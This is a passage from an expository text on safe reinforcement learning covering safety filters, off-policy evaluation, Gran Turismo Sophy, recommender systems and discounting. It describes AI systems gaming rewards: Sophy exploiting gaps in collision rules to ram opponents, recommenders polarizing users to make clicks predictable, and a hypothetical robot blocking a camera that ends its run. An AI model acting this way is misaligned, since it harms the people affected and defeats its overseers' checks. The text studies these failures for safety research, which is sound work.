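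Their algorithm extends an earlier one for bandits. There the learner can try any option at any time, so it only has to ask whether the option is safe. In an MDP, the agent may visit a new state only if it meets three conditions:

- The state is safe, judging from nearby measurements.
- The agent can reach it from the states it already knows to be safe.
- From there, the agent can return to those states without passing through an unsafe one.

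The agent then goes to the most uncertain of the permitted states where a measurement might enlarge the safe set. It takes the shortest safe path there, measures, updates its estimates and repeats. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds nearly everything it can safely reach.

They tested the method on a simulated rover in an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 meters, with a crater that the rover couldn't leave once inside. In 525 rounds, it explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. A version without the third condition soon reached a state with no safe path onward. A version that checked for a way back but not for steep slopes drove over the edge of the crater, because every place on its flat map had a way back.

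*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines exploration with shields by estimating an MDP from the agent's experience and updating the shield as the estimate changes. The shield can be no more reliable than the estimate, which is least accurate at the start, when the agent has the least experience.

### When the model is wrong

If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car now needs 50 meters to stop. A filter that assumes 5 m/s² may wait until the truck is 40 meters away before braking fully, and the car would then hit the truck at almost 9 m/s. The filter works as designed, but its safe set contains unrecoverable states.

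The simplest precaution is to assume the worst brakes the car might have, though this makes it brake earlier on dry roads. Engineers can also design for recovery. Ames and colleagues note that if the barrier condition also holds outside the safe set, the filter drives the system back in after noise or a modeling error has pushed it out. This can help a robot that drifts slightly over a line but not the car, because outside the safe set B would have to rise, and full braking only keeps B constant, even on a dry road.

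Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that a small deviation from the model can also make a predictive filter fail, because the system may reach a state from which no valid plan exists. They add a second planning problem in which plans may exceed the limits at a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and its solutions steer the system back toward states where the original filter works. The system may break a limit in the meantime, so this method is better suited to limits with some tolerance built in than to collision avoidance.

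### When the filter can't see the state

A filter also needs information about the system's current state. If the car's distance sensor is half a second late, a reading of 50 meters at 20 m/s means the truck is 40 meters away, and the driver has to brake fully at once. If the driver accelerated or braked during that half second, the distance would be different again. The filter has to permit only actions that are safe in every state compatible with the late reading.

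*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, develops shields that allow for delayed observations and tests them on a grid and in the driving simulator CARLA. A shield can handle a known delay by working out what might have happened since the last reading. But if the readings don't show whether a road is icy, the shield must either treat every road as icy or accept some risk.

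### When the filter is too cautious

These precautions make filters more restrictive, and sometimes the methods themselves restrict more than necessary. In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, the penalty for uncertainty was twice as large as it needed to be, so their agent rejected some moves that met the required safety level. The F-16 filter counts a state as safe only if its particular turn works from there, so it excludes states where only a climb or a dive would work.

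*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a similar problem with reachability. A controller taken directly from the reachability calculation never lets the safety margin shrink, so it would interfere even far from danger. The usual solution is to turn the filter on only near the edge of the safe set. Newer methods modify the calculation to let the margin shrink at a limited rate, as barrier functions do.

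More data can also reduce caution. Turchetta and colleagues' rover avoided some safe ground near the crater because it would have needed more measurements to be confident that the ground was safe. But guaranteeing safety for a whole expedition requires wider error margins, because every step beyond the known safe set uses up part of the permitted chance of failure. The researchers therefore used narrower margins in their experiment than their theorem requires, aiming for safety in each round separately instead of over all 525 rounds together.

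## Testing a policy on logged data before it acts

A safety filter needs a model of where each action leads. Developers who have no such model may still have records of how an older policy acted and what happened next. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate a new policy's reward and cost before it acts.

The logged data contains only the results of actions the old policy took, so the estimate of the new policy's performance depends on cases where the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done. These cases are common in one-step problems but quickly become rare as the number of steps grows.

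### Replaying the Yahoo records

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, describe a method called *replay*. Yahoo's front page chose articles uniformly at random for some visitors and logged whether they clicked. To test a new policy, a program works out, for each record in turn, which article the policy would have shown. It keeps the record and counts any click only if the visitor saw that article. With K articles to choose from, every record has a 1/K chance of being kept, so the kept records are a fair sample of how visitors would respond to the new policy.

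The study used about 40 million records from ten days in November 2009. About 20 articles were available at any moment, so any one policy would match about two million records. If the true click rate were 4 percent, the standard error would be only about 0.014 percentage points.

Yahoo also ran a live policy that showed everyone the article with the highest estimated click rate. Li and colleagues replayed this policy on the random records and compared the resulting click rates with the live ones. The rates were very close, both for individual articles and for each day's total. The 12.5 percent gain they reported for their personalized method, described in the first section, also came from replay.

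Replay also works for programs that keep learning, because they can learn from the kept records. A single replay could mislead if a program based all its later choices on its first visitor. But when Li and colleagues replayed three ordinary learning methods 100 times each, on random halves of a day's records, the results had a standard deviation of at most 2.4 percent of the average.

Choosing articles for visitors was not quite a one-step problem, because live visitors often saw the same article repeatedly, which probably made them less likely to click. Visitors in the random group mostly saw different articles. Li and colleagues removed this difference by counting consecutive views of the same article by the same person as one visit. Li (2023), in *Between the Theory & Practice of Contextual Bandits in Recommender Systems*, lists repeated exposure, budgets and shopping sessions among the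 ways past actions can affect later rewards, but considers the bandit assumptions good enough for many applications.

### Weighting the records

With 20 articles, replay discards 95 percent of the data. It also needs an old policy that chose at random, ideally with equal probabilities. *Inverse propensity weighting* can use records with unequal probabilities. It multiplies each recorded reward by the ratio

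ρ = π₁(a | s) / π₀(a | s)

where π₀ is the old policy and π₁ the new one. If the old policy showed an article to 10 percent of similar visitors and the new one would show it to 50 percent, each click on that article counts five times. The same weights work for costs.

The weighted average is correct in expectation if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old policy always took the same action in a given state, its records can't be reweighted to evaluate a policy that takes a different action there.

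Another option is to fit a model that predicts the reward of each action, then average its predictions over the new policy's choices. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) explains that these estimates are usually much less noisy than those from weighting, but much more biased.

### Why the weights explode over many steps

For a whole run, the weight is the probability of the trajectory under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities are the same in both, so they cancel, leaving

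w = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_H

This is convenient because nobody has to know the transition probabilities. But the weight is now a product of H ratios.

Suppose the old policy chose uniformly among ten items at every step, and the new policy always chooses the same item in a given state. The new policy matches one recorded run in 10 if runs have one step, and one in 100,000 if they have five. A million recorded runs would contain about 100,000 matches if they had one step each, and about ten if they had five. Each of those ten has a weight of 100,000, and the other runs have a weight of zero.

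Small changes to a policy cause the same problem more slowly. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the ratio at each step is either 1.2 or 0.8, so the average squared weight grows as 1.04^H. By a common rule of thumb, dividing the number of records by this average gives the number of records from the new policy that would be equally informative. A thousand one-step records are as informative as about 960 from the new policy, and a thousand 100-step records are as informative as about 20. At 500 steps, even 300 million records are equivalent to less than one.

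### Ways to reduce the noise

*Per-decision weighting* multiplies the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t, because later actions can't change an earlier reward. This makes the weighted early rewards much less noisy and assumes nothing new beyond the order of events. It doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end.

A variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This reduces the noise further but introduces a bias. If only one run matches, for example, the estimate is that run's reward. The bias disappears as the data grows. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the per-decision version of this variant as the most practical of the pure weighting methods.

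Jiang and Li's own method, *doubly robust* estimation, combines weights with a model. It first fits an estimate Q̂ of the new policy's action values, then uses the weights only to correct the errors in Q̂. For a single step, the estimate from each record is

V̂(s) + ρ · (r − Q̂(s, a))

where V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions. Suppose ρ is 5, the reward is 9, Q̂ predicted 8.5 and V̂ is 8. Plain weighting gives 45 for this record, while the doubly robust estimate is 8 + 5 × 0.5 = 10.5. For many steps, the method works backward through the run, replacing r with the reward plus the corrected estimate for the remaining steps.

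The result is unbiased even if Q̂ is poor, as long as Q̂ comes from separate records and the old policy's probabilities are known. The noise falls only if Q̂ is fairly accurate. Jiang and Li tested the method on 5,000 runs of Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Each run consisted of up to 100 random actions. Their method was more accurate than either form of weighting at every degree of difference they tried between the old and new policies.

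Even with a perfect Q̂, the estimate contains some noise. Randomness in the transitions at step t still affects it, multiplied by all the ratios before t. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased method can remove this noise if the state might have to include the entire history. A one-step problem has no earlier ratios to multiply the noise.

Further progress requires assuming that the state is smaller than the history. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) call the exponential growth in noise the "curse of horizon" and give an example where it is unnecessary. An agent moves around a circle of states. The old policy usually goes clockwise, and the new one goes counterclockwise equally often. If they do so 60 percent of the time, the average squared weight of a 100-step run is about five million. But by symmetry, both policies visit every state equally often in the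 long run, so weighting each step by its own action ratio is enough to estimate the new policy's average reward. The average squared weight is then about 1.17, however long the run is.

In general, the weight for a step is that action ratio times the state ratio d₁(s)/d₀(s), where d₁(s) and d₀(s) are how often the new and old policies visit state s. The state ratio is unknown, but a program can learn it by looking for values that satisfy a balance condition in every state. Each state's ratio must equal the average, over recorded arrivals in that state, of the previous state's ratio times the action ratio.

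This removes the product over steps in exchange for three assumptions:

- The recorded state contains everything that matters for what happens next.
- The old policy visits every state that the new one does.
- The program can represent and learn the ratio of visit frequencies accurately.

The second assumption is a serious problem for safety, because a careful old policy may never have visited the dangerous states that a new one would reach. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines these weights with a value estimate. This reduces the bias from errors in either one but doesn't guarantee less noise.

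### What this means for a limit on cost

Suppose a designer will approve a new policy only if the records show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 5 percent of its runs will contain a violation. The designer estimates this share from the weighted records and adds a margin for error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Jiang and Li suggest for such tests, gives a margin of

b · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

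Here n is the number of recorded runs, δ is 0.05, and b is the largest possible weight, which is the most one run can contribute. The table gives the margin in percentage points for the two example policies with a million recorded runs.

| Steps | Fixed choice among ten actions | Shift from 50–50 to 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.18 |
| 5 | Over 100 | 0.3 |
| 25 | Over 100 | 12 |
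| 50 | Over 100 | Over 100 |

With a margin above 5 points, even a policy that never breaks the limit fails the test. For the fixed choice among ten actions, reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 60,000 records with one step and about six trillion with five. Bounds that use the variance need fewer records, but the number still grows roughly tenfold with each step.

Researchers often use approximate bounds on a policy's cost, which can be too low. With 1,000 recorded runs of five steps, again with ten equally likely actions, there is a 99 percent chance that none of the runs matches the new policy. Every weighted cost is then zero, and so is the spread between them. A t-test, which assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, would put the upper bound on cost at zero, so any policy would pass.

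A designer can avoid this problem by estimating the share of runs *without* a violation and putting a lower bound on it. If no logged runs match the new policy, the lower bound is zero and the policy fails. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a t-test to put an upper bound on its safety measure before releasing each policy, so I would trust the result only when many of the records are relevant to the new policy.

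### Returning no policy when the evidence is weak

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a learning method around such a test. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and an acceptable probability of error δ. The method then has four steps:

1. Set aside four-fifths of the recorded runs for the final test.
2. Use the rest to find one candidate policy that looks good and seems likely to pass.
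3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the runs set aside.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The separate test data matters because testing many policies on the same records gives each one a chance to pass by luck. If two bad policies each have a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance of approving at least one can be as high as 10 percent.

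Thomas and colleagues compared three bounds. The strictest makes no assumption about the distribution of the weighted rewards, and caps very large ones to limit their influence. Capping can only lower the estimate, so it is safe for a lower bound on reward but would be unsafe for an upper bound on cost. The other two are a t-test and the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Both need fewer runs but may exceed the permitted error rate.

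On Mountain Car, the strict bound never allowed a policy change with 50 recorded runs. It allowed better policies with 900, and all three bounds led to an optimal policy with 5,000. Keeping the candidate policy closer to the old one reduced the number of runs needed from 900 to 400. In tests that alternated between collecting data and improving the policy, methods using the bootstrap could allow improvements after as few as 50 runs. The methods were permitted to accept a bad policy 5 percent of the time. With each of the three bounds, the actual rate was below 0.6 percent on Mountain Car and zero in both a small grid world and a simulation based on real advertising data.

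These guarantees assume that the future resembles the past, and they apply to one round of improvement. The original paper bounded the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds at 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ at 5 percent, the bound after ten rounds is 50 percent rather than 10 percent.

A less noisy estimate lets the method approve more good policies. When Jiang and Li used doubly robust estimation in a similar test, the approved policies improved much more than with plain weighting, which couldn't approve anything very different from the old policy. They also deliberately trained bad candidates to check whether the new test was too lenient. With 5,000 runs, the new test was at least as safe as plain weighting.

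### Tests with several limits, and alternatives

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) extends the test to several requirements at once, and its method also returns no solution if no candidate passes them all. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) divides the permitted probability of error equally among the requirements, as a union bound can divide it among steps, so each added requirement makes every bound wider.

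*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) avoids long products of ratios by estimating an MDP from the records and keeping the old policy's behavior wherever data is scarce. The method's error bound grows only linearly with the horizon if the maximum value is fixed. But the method depends on the estimated MDP, whereas weighting can provide guarantees even when there are infinitely many states.

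Researchers still use tests of this kind. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a vehicle switches to a new driving policy only if the bootstrap lower bound on that policy's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. However, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls off-policy evaluation highly unstable for cost limits and proposes a training method that doesn't use it. The paper also identifies very low cost limits as a difficult case.

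According to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), a common way to learn a constrained policy from fixed records is to limit both its expected cost and how far it may depart from the old policy that produced the records. The second limit keeps the new policy close to the available evidence, but also rules out policies that would be better and safer in ways the records don't cover. The method in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates from the records which states are still safe to continue from, and checks each action against these estimates while the policy is running. Because this safety filter is learned from the records, it can be wrong about states that the old policy rarely visited.

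## Games and recommendation compared

A racing game is difficult because each action affects many later ones, but a program can practice and crash as often as its developers like. On a news page, nothing carries over from one visitor to the next, and the difficulty is that the program's mistakes affect real people.

| | Racing game | News page with independent visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the next input | Every turn of the wheel changes the car's next position | None |
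| Delay of reward | A good line into a corner may pay off only on the straight after it | The click comes immediately or not at all |
| Simulation and reset | Developers can set up a situation and replay it | Developers have only logs and live visitors |
| Irreversible steps | A crash can ruin this race but not the next one | The page can't take back an article, but the next visitor never saw it |
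| Where to check a limit | Over several seconds of driving by both cars | On each article, before the page shows it |

### Training Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy is a program that learned to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation 4 game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony AI trained it. Sophy sets the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second, so a two-minute lap takes about 1,200 decisions.

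The game runs only in real time, but 10 to 20 consoles with up to 20 cars each produced data quickly. Sophy learned to get around a track within hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95 percent of the human players in a large set of lap times. It then trained for at least nine more days to gain a few tenths of a second. By then it had driven for more than 45,000 hours, or about five years, without hurting anyone.

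The main reward was for progress along the track. With this reward alone, the program learned to follow a fast opponent, because passing risked a collision. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. They also penalized hitting walls and leaving the course. Without the off-course penalty, the share of laps within the boundaries fell from 98 to 90 percent, and the laps were slower.

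The researchers could set up situations in the game, which helped with exploration. To pass by slipstreaming, a car has to follow an opponent closely down a long straight, which may happen a few times in a race or not at all. A retired competitive player picked a few such situations that could decide a race, and the researchers started many practice runs from variations of them. In the combination lock, this is like starting some episodes at step 15 instead of step 1. A recommender can't do this with people, because nobody can return a reader to the state of mind they were in last month.

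### Why the collision penalties needed tuning

Racing rules allow some accidental contact between cars, and human referees called stewards decide which contact to penalize. Their decisions depend on context, including how the contact affects the cars over the next few moments. The game's data showed only that two cars had touched, not who was to blame, so Sophy had no record of which contact deserved a penalty.

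Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the team's search for a substitute. They first penalized the agent for every collision. In tests against skilled players, this agent sometimes braked too early behind opponents or gave way when they approached. To make the effect clearer, the team then trained a version with very large penalties. It pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and drove on alone. Too large a penalty on cost similarly leads an agent to refuse every offer.

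Next, the team tried to penalize only collisions that Sophy had caused. The team had too few labeled examples to train a model that assigns blame, so it wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every set of rules had gaps, and Sophy learned to hit opponents in ways they didn't penalize. About a week before its first public event, in July 2021, Sophy was pushing cars out of the way and blocking so aggressively that the testers said it would be thrown out.

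The final version added up three penalties:

- a small one for any contact, whoever was at fault
- one for hitting a car from behind, proportional to the square of the difference in speed
- on the fastest track, one for collisions that Sophy had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight

The first penalty applied to every type of contact. The other two applied only to clearly bad driving, so they could be large without making Sophy avoid traffic.

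The right size for a penalty also depends on how well the program drives. Suppose passing a car earns 10 points and contact loses 100. A program that touches the other car in 20 percent of attempts loses an average of 20 points per attempt, so it should stay behind. If it improves until it touches the other car in only 2 percent of attempts, the average loss falls to 2 points and it should pass. Sony AI says a penalty on all contact no longer made Sophy timid partly because Sophy had become better at driving around other cars. A penalty that works late in training can therefore be far too high at the start.

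The other reason was a better choice of training opponents. A person may brake slightly earlier for a corner than Sophy, and a program trained only against copies of itself will then hit the car ahead. Sony AI compared three groups of opponents, training five programs against each. Programs trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and weren't competitive. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained ones gave the best results on both measures.

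Human players won the July event by 86 points to 70. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52, but it received two penalties for excessive contact on the fastest track, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Penalties during training had discouraged contact but had not ruled it out. Some contact is tolerable in a game, where a steward can slow the offender down and the next race starts with undamaged cars.

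Later work on Gran Turismo kept much of this design. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) reused Sophy's reward for racing against several opponents. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) generated reward functions automatically, and these mostly covered what the Sony team had chosen by hand: progress, passing, collisions and leaving the track.

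### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

Sophy accumulated years of driving time in training on familiar tracks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a model can play a turn-based game it has never seen, without instructions or a stated goal. The model has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning and then plan.

As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person:

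score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1 percent. Thinking between actions is free. People had solved all 135 environments at the launch, while every leading model scored below 1 percent.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Standard score is the one to use for comparing models, while the Provider Adapter score shows how well GPT-6 Astra plays with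 the memory features OpenAI built for it.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness.

Scores have risen again since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on December 4, gives both scores for two newer models.

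| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 38.3 percent comes from OpenAI's own test, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Standard harness, with 81.2 percent. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores from November, gives 97.72 percent for Fable 5.2 and 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon but doesn't name a harness. These are probably adapter scores, since the list's figures for Argon and GPT-6.2 match those in the right-hand column.

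The gap between the columns shows how much performance depends on the state. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 35.2 percent on the Standard harness and 96.7 percent with the adapter. Under the Standard harness, anything missing from the notes is lost at the next move. Astra's notes used its own compact code to record where objects were, what the controls did and which plans were unfinished.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Dependence between steps evidently didn't hinder it much in these games. But ARC Prize notes that the environments are deterministic, with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and says it isn't claiming Astra has human-level general intelligence. The score measures only progress and the number of actions. A wasted move lowers it slightly, and no move harms anyone, so a perfect score isn't evidence that a model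 would respect a limit along the way.

### When a limit on each display is enough

The designer of a news page with independent visitors can enforce most limits one display at a time. Before the system ranks items, an *eligibility filter* removes those that the page must not show to a particular visitor, such as gambling ads for a child. The designer can also remove any item whose expected harm is too high. If each display has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a complaint, a million displays cause at most 1,000 complaints on average, whatever order the visitors arrive in.

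Like a safety filter on the news page, neither check has to look beyond the current display. If the estimated chance of a complaint is wrong, only the visitors who see that article are worse off. (A shared budget still links the displays, as it did for the advertiser.)

Now suppose the same readers can return to a site that shows one item per visit, either sensational or solid. Readers click on sensational items 8 percent of the time and on solid ones 5 percent of the time. After a sensational item, 90 percent of readers return, and after a solid one, 95 percent do.

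| Items shown | Clicks per visit | Expected visits | Expected clicks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sensational | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Always solid | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 |

A myopic recommender chooses the sensational items and ends up with fewer clicks than the solid items would have earned. Although every item passed the filter, only 35 percent of its readers remain after ten visits, compared with 60 percent for the solid items. A limit on lost readers would have to apply to the whole series of visits.

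### Learning from weeks instead of clicks

Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, describe the same conflict on a video service. The service observes clicks after every ranking, return visits weekly, and subscription renewals monthly. An MDP can represent all of this in principle, but they argue that in practice the number of states is very large, the long-term rewards are rare, and it is hard to tell which of a month's rankings led to a renewal.

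The method splits the problem into two levels. The lower level uses the plentiful click data to train a small family of ranking policies, which might differ in how strongly they push down suspected clickbait. The upper level chooses one of these policies for each user and learns from weekly returns which choice works best. Because it compares only a few options, it needs much less of the scarce long-term data. In a constructed example with 50 parameters, clicks were enough to learn 49 of them, and the method needed about 98 percent fewer long-term observations.

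This makes each week a single decision in a contextual bandit, which works as long as this week's choice doesn't affect the user who arrives next week. Rastogi and colleagues assume independent contexts and only conjecture that their approach extends to problems with a changing state. If a month of clickbait changes what someone wants to watch, the weeks still depend on each other.

### Sequential recommenders on video platforms

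Several large platforms have treated recommendation as a sequential problem. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), Chen, Beutel and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, to train a YouTube recommender that chose among millions of videos. They credited each recommendation with the user's later activity as well as the immediate response.

An untrained policy would have given real users poor recommendations, so the program learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. Weighting whole histories correctly would have required multiplying many ratios together, which makes the estimates very noisy. The YouTube team kept only the ratio for the current recommendation, which introduced some bias but greatly reduced the noise. The team also adjusted the weights to account for users seeing several videos at once. In live experiments,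 these corrections increased viewing time.

Showing several videos at once creates another difficulty. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 videos from 1,000 candidates, far too many to estimate a value for each set. *SlateQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a user picks at most one video from the set, and that only this video affects the reward and the user's next state. The value of a set A in state s is then

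Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) · Q(s, i)

where P(i | s, A) is the chance that the user picks video i. The program has to learn a value for each video instead of each set. In simulations, users' interests drifted with what they watched, and planning ahead produced more engagement than choosing myopically. A live test on YouTube also found higher engagement than with a myopic ranker.

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023), by Cai, Xue and colleagues, treats recommendation on the short-video platform Kuaishou as a constrained MDP. The goal was to maximize total watch time while keeping likes, follows and shares at acceptable levels. Ordinary constrained methods worked badly, partly because every video produces some watch time while the other responses are rare. The researchers first trained a separate policy for each rare response, then trained the main policy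 to increase watch time while staying close to those policies. In live tests, this method did better than the alternatives on both watch time and interactions, and Kuaishou adopted it.

*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Kuaishou system that generates a list of videos for a whole session at once. A learned reward model scores candidate lists, and the system learns to generate lists that score higher. The list is in effect one large action, much as a whole answer was in Safe RLHF. The researchers report a 1.6 percent increase in watch time on the platform's main feed. Generating the whole list at once handles dependence within a session, but the reward doesn't directly include the session's effect on the user's interests next month.

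The limits in the Kuaishou work protect other kinds of engagement but don't restrict the system's influence on people. Engagement can rise because the system serves a user's existing interests better or because it shifts the user toward interests that are easier to serve.

### The incentive to change a user's preferences

Suppose a reader clicks 40 percent of the moderate articles a news app shows. If the app shows partisan articles instead, the reader clicks 20 percent of the first five, but those five change the reader's taste, and the reader then clicks 60 percent of the partisan articles that follow.

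| Visits | Clicks from moderate articles | Clicks from partisan articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 10 |

A myopic recommender, which maximizes clicks only on the current visit, never starts showing the partisan articles. A recommender that maximizes clicks over 20 visits does start showing them, even though its objective doesn't include changing anyone's opinions. Each article may be acceptable on its own, so an eligibility filter would let them all through.

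Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) call this *user tampering* in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They used causal diagrams to show that a recommender rewarded for long-term engagement can gain by changing the user. In their simulation of a political content recommender, a standard Q-learning program consistently learned to polarize users with early recommendations, which made their later clicks more predictable.

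Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the same incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of simulated users' interactions to predict how preferences would change under a recommender not yet deployed. They defined a region of safe shifts, such as those close to the changes users would undergo without the system's interference. Recommenders trained only for long-term engagement shifted preferences in ways the researchers considered manipulative. Recommenders that were also penalized for leaving the safe region avoided these shifts and still produced engagement.

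The two papers differ on the remedy. Carroll and colleagues think designers can estimate harmful shifts before deployment and train against them. Evans and Kasirzadeh examined earlier proposals for preventing reward tampering, found them insufficient to prevent user tampering, and concluded that safe systems of this kind would need a fundamentally different design.

Both simulations show that a learning program will exploit changeable preferences if they exist. They can't show how changeable real preferences are, because the researchers wrote the rules for how their simulated users changed.

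### What experiments with people have found

Experiments on real feeds have had mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant effect on political polarization.

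In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of consenting X users for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Seeing less content that was hostile toward the other party made people feel about 2 points warmer toward that party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about 2 points colder.

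These results are compatible. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects of those changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, people with a chronological feed saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. The second experiment shows that the order of a feed can affect people's feelings, at least slightly and briefly.

Neither experiment tested for user tampering. Such a test would compare a recommender trained for long-term engagement with a myopic one, and check whether the first moved people toward interests that were easier to satisfy. Political attitudes are also only one kind of preference, and they may be more stable than a taste for a certain kind of video.

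### What a limit on influence would have to measure

One way to write such a limit is

Σₜ d(uₜ, ũₜ) ≤ L

Here uₜ is a user's preferences at step t, ũₜ is what they would have been under some baseline, and d is the distance between them. The constraint has the same form as any other limit on total cost, but each part is hard to obtain.

The preferences uₜ don't appear in the logs. A user who clicks on more cooking videos may have become more interested in cooking, or may be seeing fewer alternatives. Surveys can help distinguish the two, but platforms can't survey everyone after every video.

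The baseline ũₜ describes something that didn't happen, but a platform can estimate it on average by randomly assigning some users to a different recommender and comparing the groups. However, if a recommender moves half its users to the left and half to the right, the average shift can be zero while polarization rises. Someone also has to choose the baseline, and no feed is neutral. A chronological feed favors accounts that post often, and a random one would influence people too.

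Choosing the distance d requires judging which changes are bad. Someone who watches beginners' guitar lessons for a year will probably want harder ones, and a limit that treated this change as harm would make the service worse. The designer also has to decide which shifts belong in Carroll and colleagues' safe region.

A small allowance for each display or each day can't replace the limit. A shift of 0.1 points a day is negligible on a 100-point scale, but if the shifts all go the same way and last, they add up to more than 36 points in a year. They are also very hard to detect early. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes about 320,000 people in each group for a 0.1-point difference to be twice its standard error, compared with 800 for a 2-point difference.

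A platform could therefore measure its influence over weeks much more easily than from one display to the next. But it would then find an excessive shift only after it had happened, and it can't reset its users.

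## Limiting how far ahead a system optimises

A recommender rewarded only for the current click gains nothing by changing its users' tastes. Designers can use this by making training ignore distant rewards, so that the system has no incentive to learn plans whose rewards come late. The drawback is that it also has no incentive to learn many sensible precautions, because their benefits come late too.

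### One discount factor and two plans

Suppose a robot has to push one box into a hole and earns 1 point for every box that goes in. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when a box falls. The intended plan takes three moves. But the robot can also push one box in front of the camera, push a second box into the hole on move 8, and then push the first one in on move 12.

A different robot will lose 5 points when one of its joints fails in 20 steps, unless it spends 1 point on oiling the joint now. The table shows what each outcome is worth at the start for several values of the discount factor γ.

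| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | One box | Blocked camera, two boxes | Loss avoided by oiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
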